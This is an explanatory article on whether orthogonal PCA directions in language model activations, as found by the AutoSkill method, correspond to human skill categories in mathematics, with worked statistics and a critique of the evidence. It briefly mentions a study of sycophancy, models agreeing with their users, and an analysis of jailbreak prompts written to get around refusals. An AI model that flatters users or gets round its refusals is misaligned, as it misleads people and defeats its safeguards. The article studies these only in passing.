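# Orthogonal skill directions in language model activations, and whether they match human capability categories

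## Activations, directions and skill categories

A language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. To make each prediction, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of stages. Interpretability researchers, who study how these networks work internally, treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They look for directions in that space along which a recognisable property of the text changes, such as its language or sentiment. Some now look for skills in the same way. A skill here means a recurring pattern in how a model handles tasks, which may not match any ability a person would name.

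In 1991, Elman applied principal component analysis to a small recurrent network to follow how its internal state moved as it processed a sentence word by word (recounted in Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). In April 2026, Kang, Dabas and colleagues used the same analysis on mathematical solutions in two much larger models, in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*. Their method, AutoSkill, produces a set of mutually perpendicular directions. They treat these directions as the model's own skills and prefer them to human subject labels as a guide for further training.

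### From text to activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers. A layer takes the token's vector, mixes in information from earlier tokens and outputs an updated vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so processing a 1,000-token solution produces about 131 million numbers.

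Comparing whole texts requires reducing each one to a single vector, a step called pooling. Kang and colleagues join the activations of all layers end to end, which in Llama3-8B gives 131,072 numbers per token. For mathematical reasoning, they then average over the tokens, because patterns such as symbolic manipulation run through the entire solution. For safety, they keep only the position where the model starts its answer, because whether it refuses or complies is largely determined there. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how to switch a model from one language to another, uses the activations at the final token of each sentence and treats every layer separately.

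In an average of activations over 1,000 tokens, a decisive five-token step contributes half a percent, while notation, vocabulary and layout contribute at nearly every token. A direction found in averaged activations may therefore reflect what a text is about as much as how the model reasons through it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The search for directions is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's representation space. Its best-known precursor is a 2013 finding about word vectors, that the difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the term, and counts 447 new papers using it in 2025.

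AutoSkill takes its version of the linear representation hypothesis from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which identifies three senses in which people had been using "linear". In the subspace sense, the differences between all pairs such as "king" and "queen" lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear classifier, called a probe, can read the concept from an activation. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the activation, called steering, changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. The paper formally defines each sense and proves that, under its assumptions, the three are connected.

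Their experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and 27 concepts, including verb tense, capitalisation, grammatical number and translation from English to French. For each concept, they averaged the differences over many word pairs, then checked whether the difference for a pair left out of the average pointed the same way. The left-out pairs matched the average direction much more closely than random word pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. When they added the male-to-female direction to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

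That is good evidence for a narrow claim. The concepts are properties of single words, such as a plural ending, and are very different from a skill such as constructing a proof. The theory covers only the last layer, just before the model picks a token. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers, whose activations make up most of what AutoSkill analyses.

Days of the week and months of the year are known exceptions because they lie on a circle, which needs two dimensions, in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, according to work that Lee and colleagues review. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form of the hypothesis, that *all* features are linear directions, "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak form, that *some* features are linear directions, is hard to refute because a defender can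 dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset.

Nanda and colleagues studied a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones were 62% to 75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Black and white, the categories a human spectator would use first, matched the model's activations less well than "mine" and "yours".

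### Principal component analysis

Probes and word pairs require a researcher to name the concept beforehand, but principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If each of *n* texts is pooled into a vector of *D* numbers, these vectors form the rows of an *n* × *D* matrix.

1. Centre the matrix: subtract from each column its mean. This removes what all the texts share and leaves the differences between them. Call the result X.
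2. Take any direction, a vector w of length 1. The score of each text on w is its projection, and the list of all scores is Xw. The variance of these scores is wᵀSw, where S = XᵀX/(n − 1) is the covariance matrix.
3. Choose w to make that variance as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero, with the length of w held at 1, gives Sw = λw. So w has to be an eigenvector of S, a vector that S stretches without turning, and the factor λ equals the variance along it. The eigenvector with the largest λ is the first principal component.
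4. Repeat the search among directions at right angles to those already found. This gives the remaining eigenvectors in order of variance. Scores on different components are uncorrelated, because wⱼᵀSwₖ = λₖwⱼᵀwₖ = 0.

A computer can find the principal components directly from the singular value decomposition, which writes X as UΣWᵀ. The columns of U and of W are orthogonal unit vectors, and Σ holds the singular values, a list of non-negative numbers in descending order. The squared singular values of a matrix are the non-zero eigenvalues of the matrix times its transpose, a standard result in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). The columns of W are therefore the principal components, the variance along component *k* is σₖ²/(n − 1), and its share of the total is σₖ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. This avoids building the covariance matrix, which would have about 17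 billion entries with 131,072 numbers per text.

In *Principal component analysis*, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) analysed nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounted for 78.8% of the variance and weighted all nine measurements with the same sign, so they interpreted it as overall size. The second accounted for 16.7% and contrasted length with height and width, which they interpreted as shape. They chose both names after seeing the results. AutoSkill's directions are also named afterwards, based on the texts at the two ends, or poles, of each direction.

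The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, as Jolliffe and Cadima note, so two models do not differ merely because calculus sits at the positive pole in one and the negative pole in the other. The result also depends on scale. In a vector that joins many layers, those whose activations vary over a larger numerical range weigh more, unless the researcher standardises the columns first. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, lists among the method's assumptions that high variance means high importance, and calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. The language-switching study mentioned above did not rely on it, because it kept 150 components per layer and used labelled sentences to pick the one that best separated the two languages.

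### How PCA can mix two skills

Shlens also lists orthogonality as an assumption. It makes the problem easy to solve, but it has a drawback that a small example shows.

Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for algebraic manipulation and for writing proofs, and the texts under study have variance 1 along each. Suppose also that the texts' algebra and proof scores have a correlation of 0.6. The covariance matrix then has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Its eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two skill directions, each scaled to length 1. The variance along the sum is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6)/2 = 1.6, which is 80% of the total of 2. The variance along the difference is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6)/2 = 0.4. Ignoring sign, each eigenvector lies at 45 degrees to both skill directions, a cosine of 0.71.

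PCA has returned two orthogonal directions, but neither is a skill. Somebody who read the texts at both ends of each direction would probably call the first "heavy versus light mathematics" and the second "algebra versus proof". Those labels would describe the texts fairly, but they wouldn't show that the model has two separate skill directions, each halfway between the two PCA returned. PCA doesn't find the skill directions because it requires uncorrelated scores as well as perpendicular directions, and the true skills are perpendicular but have correlated scores.

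How much mixing occurs depends on the variances as well as the correlation:

| Variances of the two skills | Correlation | Variances PCA returns | Share of first component | Cosine of first component with each skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 80% | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 and 0.95 | 52.5% | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.6 | 4.42 and 0.58 | 88% | 0.94 and 0.33 |
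| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 50% | arbitrary |

If two skills have equal variance, even a slight correlation makes each component an equal mix of both. If one skill varies much more than the other, the first component stays close to that skill. The correlation may come from the text collection rather than the model. For example, if algebra and proof tended not to appear together in the collection, with a correlation of −0.6, the first component would be their difference and the second their sum, even though the model had not changed.

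*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. For each of three models, it identifies the output words that the top ten principal components make more likely. One end of the components promotes analytical words such as "reasoning" and "formally". The other end promotes words of agreement ("indeed", "correct"), but also rare programming terms with no clear connection to agreement. The paper concludes that its components carry both sycophancy and noise.

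PCA is still a good method for compression. As Shlens points out, no other set of directions of the same size reconstructs the data with a smaller mean squared error. In the example, though, the sum and the difference span the same plane as the two skills, so either pair reconstructs the data perfectly. Statisticians who care about the axes inside the plane often use factor analysis, which models what the variables share and lets the user rotate the result. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis to models' benchmark scores, using rotations that favour factors with few large weights. In the example, a rotation of 45 degrees would recover algebra and proof, but the covariance matrix does not identify that rotation as the correct one. Choosing it requires an assumption about what a skill looks like.

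PCA is also unreliable when two components have nearly the same variance. A round cloud of points has no longest axis, so the one PCA finds depends on chance variation in the sample. In *The curse of isotropy*, Szwagier and Pennec (2023) derived a threshold for this problem, assuming normally distributed data. With 1,000 samples, they argue, two neighbouring components whose variances differ by less than 21% of the larger should be treated as having equal variance, and an analyst should interpret only the plane they span. Nearly every classical dataset they checked had at least one such pair, sometimes among the leading components. For 50,000 samples, the size of AutoSkill's pool of mathematical solutions, their formula gives a threshold of about 4%.

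In the example with correlation 0.6, the gap is 75%, so the mixture would recur almost unchanged in every new sample. A component can therefore be stable across samples and still be a mixture.

### Three kinds of human category

Researchers compare such directions with several kinds of human category. School subjects, such as algebra, geometry or biology, divide knowledge by topic. Benchmark task types divide test items by the output they require, such as a short numerical answer, a choice among four options or a working program. Cognitive domains, such as memory or reasoning, divide abilities by the mental function that psychologists or neuroscientists think they depend on. A word problem about two trains is algebra by subject and a short-answer question by task type, and it draws on at least reasoning and language comprehension. A direction could match a category in one of these groupings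 without matching any in the others.

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed cognitive scheme with 14 domains and 91 subskills in three layers. The reasoning domain, for instance, includes deductive, inductive, causal and analogical inference. The "primitive" layer contains perception, attention and memory. The "constructed" layer contains reasoning, emotion, theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) and two kinds of language competence, one for literal meaning and one for meaning in context. The "integrative" layer contains metacognition, social reasoning, planning, creativity, cultural competence and moral reasoning. The attention domain is unrelated to the transformer component of the same name.

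Fang and colleagues proposed their taxonomy partly because task types do not isolate abilities. When a model fails a reasoning benchmark, the score does not show whether the failure was in reasoning, memory, or the coordination of the two. They based the taxonomy on human development and on judgements about which abilities support which others, and they state explicitly that it does not model what happens inside a language model. A match between its categories and directions in activations would therefore be a discovery, and the lack of one would not count against the taxonomy on its own terms.

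Their domains also overlap by design. Fang and colleagues used language models to label 15,934 research papers, and found theory of mind and social reasoning together about 31 times as often as expected by chance, though in only 62 papers. This measures how researchers group topics, not how models work, but it suggests that categories people regard as intertwined are unlikely to match perpendicular directions one to one. Experts also disagree somewhat about how to apply the categories. Two cognitive scientists who independently labelled 50 of the papers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

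### Measuring agreement

A direction gives each text a score rather than a category label, so one way to compare directions with human categories is to first sort the texts into groups by their activations. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) then measures how well these groups match the human ones. It counts the pairs of texts that both groupings place in the same group, subtracts the number expected by chance given the group sizes, and divides by the largest value that difference could take. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

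In an example with three algebra and three geometry problems, a model-based grouping puts all three algebra problems and one geometry problem in one cluster and the other two geometry problems in a second. Of the 15 possible pairs, 6 share a subject, 7 share a cluster, and 4 share both. The number expected by chance to share both is 6 × 7/15 = 2.8, and the index uses the average of 6 and 7, or 6.5, as the maximum. The index is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. One misplaced problem out of six lowers the index from 1 to 0.32, so a low value in a small study can result from a single misplaced problem.

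The index can also be low when the model-based clusters are consistent with the subject labels but finer. If the clusters never mix subjects but split each subject's three problems into a pair and a single problem, the index is only 0.38. Telling a finer grouping from a conflicting one requires looking at the clusters themselves.

Epsilon squared, which doesn't require clustering, measures how much of the variation in rank lies between the categories when all texts are ranked by their score on a direction. If the three algebra problems hold ranks 1, 2 and 3 and the geometry problems 4, 5 and 6, the average ranks are 2 and 5. The squared distances of all six ranks from the overall mean of 3.5 add up to 17.5. Replacing each rank with its category average reduces that sum to 13.5, so epsilon squared is 13.5/17.5 = 0.77. If the algebra problems hold ranks 1, 4 and 5 instead, it falls to 0.01.

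As the example shows, even perfect separation need not give 1, because texts within a category still differ in rank. For two large categories of equal size, the maximum is 0.75. Randomly assigned labels also give a value above 0 on average. With 14 categories and 100 texts, that average is 0.13, so a value of about 0.13 would not be evidence of a match.

### Two questions for each case

Every study of skill directions raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the directions are real and useful to the model, and whether they match human-defined categories.

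Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a feature has formed in the activations, so that a linear probe can recover it, from the claim that the model uses the feature to produce its output. A successful probe supports only the first claim, because information can be present in an activation without affecting anything downstream. To show that the model uses the feature, a researcher has to steer along the direction or remove it, and observe the corresponding change in the output. A researcher who finds directions with PCA should also check whether they recur in a new sample of texts, and whether some rotation of them would serve the same purpose better.

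Testing whether directions match human categories requires labels and measures such as the ARI and epsilon squared, because intervention results don't determine the answer. For example, the sum of the algebra and proof directions could steer a model well, since moving along it strengthens both skills, but match no school subject. A direction could also separate algebra from geometry almost perfectly because the two use different symbols, even if the model doesn't use that direction to solve problems in either.

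## Principal components of mathematical reasoning in Llama and Qwen

A subject label such as "geometry" is the same for every model. Kang and colleagues regard this as a drawback when the aim is to change one particular model, because two models may organise the same material differently. They applied AutoSkill to Llama3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model tuned to follow instructions, and Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from Alibaba, using the same 50,000 mathematical solutions for both.

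### From three requirements to an orthogonal basis

Kang and colleagues set three requirements for a useful set of skills. The set should be compositional, so that skills combine to describe complex behaviour. It should be compact, so that a small number of skills gives full coverage without overlap. They argue that human lists fail this requirement because nobody can enumerate every skill and the descriptions overlap. The set should also be grounded in the model's own representations. They conclude that skills should form an orthogonal basis of activation space. The skills are then compositional because basis vectors combine to describe any point in the space, and grounded because the space is the model's own. Orthogonality makes the set compact because "redundancy cannot arise by construction".

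The first and last requirements do little to narrow the choice, because every basis describes each point as a combination of its vectors, and every direction in activation space, even a random one, belongs to the model's own representations. The argument therefore depends on compactness, which requires that the skills be few and not overlap. Orthogonality does not make them few, since a set of 50,000 solutions can have up to 49,999 principal components. AutoSkill gets a short list by keeping only the first five or ten, which assumes that the components with the highest variance are the most important.

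Orthogonality excludes one kind of overlap, since no direction in the set can be even partly rebuilt from the others. But the directions may still not be separate skills, as with the sum and the difference of algebra and proof in the earlier example. Conversely, if two real skills share a step, their directions may not be at right angles, in which case no orthogonal set can contain both.

Orthogonal directions can still have overlapping labels. OpenAI's GPT-5, which wrote AutoSkill's labels, summarised one end of Llama's second component as "Elementary numeric computations" and one end of the third as "Elementary numeric calculations".

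Kang and colleagues count each component as two skills, one per pole. This adds an assumption to the three requirements, because a solution that moves towards one pole must move away from the other. For example, Llama's first component runs from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about discrete objects such as graphs. A solution that works out a hard integral and then makes an argument about graphs could score near the middle, and so could one that does neither.

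### From solutions to scores

The solutions come from Llama-Nemotron, a public training dataset. Stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B generated these solutions. AutoSkill's directions therefore describe how Llama and Qwen represent another model's reasoning when they process it, which may differ from how they represent reasoning they generate themselves.

The procedure has four steps:

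1. Pool each solution into one vector, with all layers joined and the first and last tokens left out of the average.
2. Stack the 50,000 averages into a matrix, centre it and apply PCA.
3. Score every solution on each component by the cosine between its average vector and the component.
4. Show GPT-5 the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring solutions and ask it to describe the contrast.

Step 2 does not standardise the numbers, so layers with larger activations have more influence on the components. Kang and colleagues measured each layer's share of each component's length and found that it grows gradually from the "upper" to the "lower" layers. Activations usually grow with depth in such models, so "lower" probably means nearer the output. If so, the components could reflect wording and notation more strongly, because the last layers prepare the choice of the next token.

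As a check, they extracted components from the top, middle and bottom layers separately and correlated them with the components from all layers. Components with the same number were highly correlated, even for the top layers, which have the smallest norms, though the correlations were lower for the middle layers. The main axes therefore probably don't result from the norms alone. But this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives and passes much of that vector on unchanged.

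Step 3 raises a different problem. The paper's first equation defines the score of solution *i* on component *k* as

sᵢₖ = (aᵢ · wₖ) / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖wₖ‖),

where aᵢ is the solution's average vector and wₖ the component. PCA worked on centred vectors, but aᵢ is the paper's symbol for the vector before centring. If the equation is meant literally, every numerator includes the same constant, the projection of the overall mean onto the component. Dividing by each solution's own length then turns this constant into a difference between solutions.

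Suppose the mean projection onto the component is 10. Solution A has a projection of 11 and a vector of length 110, so it scores 11/110 = 0.10. Solution B has a projection of 10 and a vector of length 90, so it scores 10/90 = 0.11 and ranks above A. The effect is harmless if all the vectors have nearly the same length, but Kang and colleagues do not report how much the lengths vary.

Centring the vectors would remove the constant, but ranking solutions by cosine would still differ from ranking them by projection. A solution that deviates only slightly from the average, but entirely along one component, has a cosine of 1 with that component. It would rank above a solution that lies much further along the component but also deviates in other directions. The poles would therefore contain the solutions most closely aligned with the component rather than those with the largest projections in either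 direction, even though PCA selects components to spread out the projections.

### What the 90% figure means

Kang and colleagues report that the top five or ten components account for over 90% of the variance. They interpret this as a strong concentration of "reasoning primitives", a few basic skills that underlie thousands of long solutions.

Parts of the procedure would concentrate the variance somewhat regardless of what the texts contained. Averaging over thousands of tokens removes most of the variation within a solution, and joining all layers repeatedly counts any pattern that persists across them. In their separate study of safety, Kang and colleagues used one token and one layer of a Mistral model. There, 25 components retained only 73% of the variance among 1,494 jailbreak prompts, which are texts written to get around a model's refusals. The texts and model also differed, so this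 is not a controlled comparison, but the result is consistent with pooling contributing to the 90%.

A few coordinates with huge values could contribute too. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that a single coordinate held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and one held 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. In OLMo-3, the largest share was 1.4%. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance raised the effective number of dimensions from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama.

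These models are closely related to the two that AutoSkill used, so its 90% may partly reflect a few very large coordinates. But AutoSkill's averages skip the first token, where such extreme values are most common, which should reduce the problem. Repeating the PCA on standardised activations would show how much of the 90% remains.

Kang and colleagues give a combined figure rather than the variance of each component, so readers also cannot check whether neighbouring components, such as Llama's ninth and tenth, are distinct by Szwagier and Pennec's threshold.

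### The axes and their labels

GPT-5's short labels for the components are:

| Component | Llama, positive pole | Llama, negative pole | Qwen, positive pole | Qwen, negative pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbolic calculus derivations | Conceptual discrete reasoning | Combinatorial strategy proofs | Symbolic calculus computations |
| 2 | Elementary numeric computation | Advanced theoretical analysis | Elementary numeric computation | Abstract theorem reasoning |
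| 3 | Short arithmetic answers | Long rigorous proofs | Abstract proof arguments | Concrete numeric, geometry |
| 4 | Procedural geometry derivations | Concise analytic identities | Elementary numeric calculations | Exploratory geometric proofs |
| 5 | Advanced, exploratory, long | Basic algebra, direct solutions | Closed-form symbolic algebra | Numerical iterative analysis |
| 6 | Advanced, abstract, symbolic | Applied, geometry, numeric | – | – |
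| 7 | Abstract algebraic structures | Calculus function analysis | – | – |
| 8 | Rigorous well-posed higher maths | Speculative, ad hoc reasoning | – | – |
| 9 | Proofs, structural, analytical | Procedural calculus, computational | – | – |
| 10 | Deep multi-step, proof-style | Simple algebraic computations | – | – |

The labels depend on the prompt Kang and colleagues used. They present two groups of solutions and ask for the main contrasts, then for one pair of short keywords. They give three sample pairs: natural-language analysis versus symbolic derivations, step-by-step derivations versus advanced operations, and heavy reasoning versus straightforward reasoning. All three describe procedure or style rather than subject. The prompt therefore encourages labels that would support the study's conclusion about procedure.

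A convincing label is also weak evidence that a direction is special. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Annotators read the sentences that scored highest on a direction and looked for a common pattern. They found a pattern in 80% of cases for 25 of the model's own coordinates and in 82% of cases for 33 random directions. For random sets of sentences, the rate was 14%. The patterns were real similarities between sentences, but random directions revealed them just as often as the model's own coordinates did. Kang and colleagues report no labels for random directions, which would be the natural comparison.

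The labels also depend on the choice of texts. In the same experiment, one BERT coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of sentences. All of AutoSkill's mathematical labels come from one collection. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that top-scoring examples show only what a direction correlates with, so other methods are also needed to identify a network's basic units of computation.

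Llama's eighth component shows how a fault in the data can appear as a skill. The short label for its negative pole is "Speculative, ad hoc reasoning". GPT-5 wrote in a longer description that this group consists largely of broken questions, with missing data or expressions, and that the solutions contain guesses or point to the missing information. The component may separate complete questions from incomplete ones, and the style of reasoning may follow from that. Even so, the solutions at this pole were the best training data for Llama of all 20 poles.

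### How different the two models are

Kang and colleagues conclude from the table that the two models organise mathematics along different axes. Symbolic calculus, for instance, is at the positive pole of Llama's first component and the negative pole of Qwen's. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so only the pole opposite calculus can show a difference between the models. That pole contains conceptual problems about graphs, tournaments and coverings in Llama, and combinatorial games in Qwen. The solutions to these games use symmetry, parity or strategy-stealing, an argument that one player could always copy the other's winning strategy.

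In GPT-5's full descriptions, both of these groups consist of discrete problems with little algebra and often yes-or-no answers. The second components are even more alike. In both models, one pole has elementary number theory with primes and modular arithmetic, and the other has advanced analysis that relies on named theorems. Both descriptions mention the Paley–Wiener theorem, a result about Fourier transforms.

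Kang and colleagues also say that Llama's axes for short answers versus long proofs and for rigorous versus speculative reasoning have no clear counterpart in Qwen. But Qwen's fourth component contrasts short routine problems with long olympiad-style ones, and GPT-5 lists length among that component's contrasts. The rigour axis is Llama's eighth component, and Qwen's published list stops at the fifth, so a later Qwen component could match it.

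Kang and colleagues compare only the labels of the Llama and Qwen components, and labels can differ for similar groups of texts. Since both models processed the same solutions, it would be easy to measure how closely the components match by correlating the 50,000 scores on each Llama component with those on each Qwen component.

### Procedure or subject

Kang and colleagues compared the axes with school subjects by giving each solution a subject label from an earlier human-designed scheme and plotting the solutions on the first two components. Some subjects, such as number theory and calculus, separated fairly well along the second component, which runs from numerical solutions to theoretical derivations, but subjects did not separate along the first. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model's skills centre on procedure, while human labels usually follow subject or difficulty.

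The plot supports a modest version of this claim, that the direction of greatest variance does not simply sort solutions by subject. But the full claim is about the axes as a whole, and the plot shows only two components, one of which did separate some subjects. Kang and colleagues judged the separation by eye and reported no measure of agreement. They could easily have computed epsilon squared from the scores and subject labels they already had.

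GPT-5's descriptions also fit the conclusion poorly. All 15 full descriptions contrast methods or styles of reasoning, but 13 also contrast mathematical subjects, and nine list the subject first. At least nine contrast elementary with advanced problems or simple with complex ones, although difficulty is one of the human categories from which the axes supposedly differ. Four explicitly mention length. Llama's seventh component, which has groups, rings and fields at one end and the functions of calculus at the other, could match the division between two university courses.

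Subject and procedure are hard to tell apart in these descriptions because they are correlated in mathematics. Integrals require symbolic manipulation, and problems about graphs usually require verbal argument. A direction that separated problems only by subject would still have poles that differ in procedure, and GPT-5 could describe either difference.

In the plot, subjects do not separate along Llama's first component, yet GPT-5 describes one pole as calculus and differential equations and the other as discrete mathematics. Both can be true if the subjects differ at the two ends but mix in the middle, where most solutions lie. The label would then describe the ends well but the component as a whole poorly, which matters because Kang and colleagues later use the same scores to divide the entire pool into two halves for training.

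### Could the text alone reveal the same structure?

Kang and colleagues also tested whether they could find similar groups in the solutions' text without using Llama's activations. They turned each solution into a vector with a text-embedding model, which is trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, and sorted these vectors into between two and ten clusters. They judged the clusters by their silhouette score. Each text's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is its average distance to the other texts in its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that the clusters overlap.

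The best score was 0.056, with eight clusters, which means a typical text is only about 6% closer to its own cluster than to the next closest one. By a common rule of thumb, scores below 0.25 indicate no substantial structure. None of the eight clusters, when used to train Llama, beat random samples of similar size by a full percentage point on average.

Kang and colleagues infer from this that the useful patterns come "exclusively from activation patterns", but their comparison is too uneven to support that conclusion. They looked for clusters in the text vectors but for directions in the activations, and points can vary strongly along a direction without forming clusters. They report no silhouette score for the activations. Many embedding models also read only the first few hundred tokens of a text, while these solutions are thousands of tokens long. Applying PCA to embeddings of the full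 solutions would be a fairer test.

### Evidence from studies that separate method and subject

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, report the agreement statistic that AutoSkill lacks, but for a different kind of measurement. They had eight models solve 3,800 problems from five collections, then ran each model again over its own solutions. For each part of the network, they combined how strongly it was active with how sensitive the prediction error was to its weights. The study tests the broader claim that a model's internal activity follows method more than subject, but it does not test AutoSkill's components because its figures measure strength rather than direction.

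They clustered the solutions separately for each model and collection. The clusters matched the collections' subject labels poorly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.10, compared with 0.38 for clusters based on the words of the same solutions. Most clusters mixed subjects, so the low index can't be explained by clusters dividing each subject into finer groups. In the two collections of competition problems, only one of 86 clusters had more than 70% of its solutions from a single subject. The clusters were also weakly separated, with an average silhouette score of 0.20, although every set did better than 200 random groupings with the same cluster sizes.

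Two language models then judged whether the solutions at the centre of each cluster shared a specific method. They found one in 82% and 77% of the real clusters, but in only 6% and 11% of control groups drawn at random from other clusters. However, the BERT experiment showed that groups chosen along a random direction can also pass such a test.

Goudarzi and colleagues also asked models to solve the same problem by different methods. For 60% to 96% of problems, depending on the model, at least two of the requested methods fell in different clusters. In seven of the eight models, only 16% to 30% of paraphrased problems fell in a different cluster from the original. Part of the gap arises because a problem with several method prompts has several chances to change cluster.

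In the smallest Qwen model, 28% of paraphrases changed cluster. Sets of three prompts for different methods fell into at least two clusters 64% of the time, but this would happen about 60% of the time if each prompt changed cluster by chance as often as the paraphrases did. For Ministral-8B, the actual rate was 94%, compared with about 45% expected by chance. The evidence that clusters follow the method is strong for Ministral-8B but weak for the smallest Qwen model.

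The same group also tested the distinction in training. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) wrote problems in which subject and method vary separately. One set pairs each of two subjects, probability and combinatorics, with each of two methods, finding a quantity that stays the same (invariant reasoning) and counting one collection in two ways (double counting). They trained models on one of the four combinations and tested them on another that shared either its method or its subject.

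Training on the same method worked better in all 20 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. A second set, with number theory, geometry and two other methods, gave the same result in another 20 comparisons, by an average of 14.3 points. The wording of the problems cannot easily explain this, because problems that shared a subject resembled each other more than problems that shared a method. However, a language model generated the problems, and the researchers kept only those with a clear method, so ordinary mathematics may show a smaller difference.

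These results make it more plausible that procedure affects a model independently of subject, but they do not show that AutoSkill's components capture procedure. The crossed problems could test this directly. If Llama's first component reflects procedure, invariant-reasoning solutions should have similar scores on it in probability and combinatorics, and their scores should differ from those of double-counting solutions in both subjects.

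## Using the mathematical axes to select training data and steer

GPT-5's labels describe the solutions at the ends of each component, but they cannot show whether the components matter to a model's performance. Kang and colleagues tested this by training models on solutions selected along each component and by steering a model along the components while it ran. Their case for model-native skills depends mainly on these interventions.

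### Training on half of the pool

Kang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to produce a given set of example answers. For each component, they ranked the 50,000 solutions by score and split the ranking in half. The top 25,000 solutions became the training set for the positive pole, and the bottom 25,000 became the set for the negative pole. This gave 20 training sets for Llama's ten components and ten for Qwen's five. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set for one pass. For comparison, they trained another copy on 25,000 solutions drawn at random.

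A half contains many solutions besides the extreme ones that GPT-5 described. Halves from different components also overlap. If the scores on two components are unrelated, a half from one shares about 50% of its solutions with a half from the other.

The tests were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (varied problems up to competition level) and a set from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the hardest of the three. The main measure is Pass@1, the percentage of single attempts that are correct. Each cell below gives the score after training on random solutions, then the score after training on solutions AutoSkill selected.

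| Model and number of solutions | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, 1,000 | 30.58 → 34.50 | 75.96 → 77.50 | 5.57 → 6.75 |
| Llama3-8B, 25,000 | 41.38 → 49.25 | 69.00 → 70.75 | 11.75 → 15.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 10,000 | 50.00 → 60.75 | 86.00 → 84.50 | 20.00 → 28.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 25,000 | 51.50 → 54.75 | 70.46 → 73.43 | 20.25 → 23.64 |

Before this training, Llama scored 23.0 on MATH-500. Using randomly chosen solutions raised its score by about 18 points, and selection added another 8. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on stronger models' solutions, regardless of which solutions were used.

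The paper's abstract reports relative gains of "up to 20% on MATH-500 and 41% on AMC". The 20% corresponds to 49.25 against 41.06, which differs slightly from the paper's other figure for the random baseline. The 41% matches the negative half of the pool on Llama's sixth component, which scored 16.56 on AMC against 11.74. AutoSkill selected a different half for Llama, and that half gained 31% on AMC. The AMC set has 83 problems, so a 41% gain is about four more problems solved.

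The other two tests probably used fewer problems than their names suggest. If Llama had answered all 500 problems of MATH-500 eight times each, its score could have been any multiple of 0.025. Allowing for rounding, all 20 of its scores are multiples of 0.125, which is what eight answers to each of 100 problems would produce. The GSM8K scores follow the same pattern. The gain of 7.87 points on MATH-500 would then come from only 100 problems, and another sample of that size might have favoured a different half.

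### Choosing a direction with small experiments

Training a model on every half takes a lot of compute, so Kang and colleagues looked for a way to predict which half would work best using less. In a pilot run, they trained Llama on only 1,000 solutions for each pole. Across the 20 halves, the pilot scores on MATH-500 had a correlation of 0.73 with the scores after full training (rank correlation 0.68). Steering towards each pole without any training predicted the full results almost as well, with a correlation of 0.68 (rank correlation 0.62).

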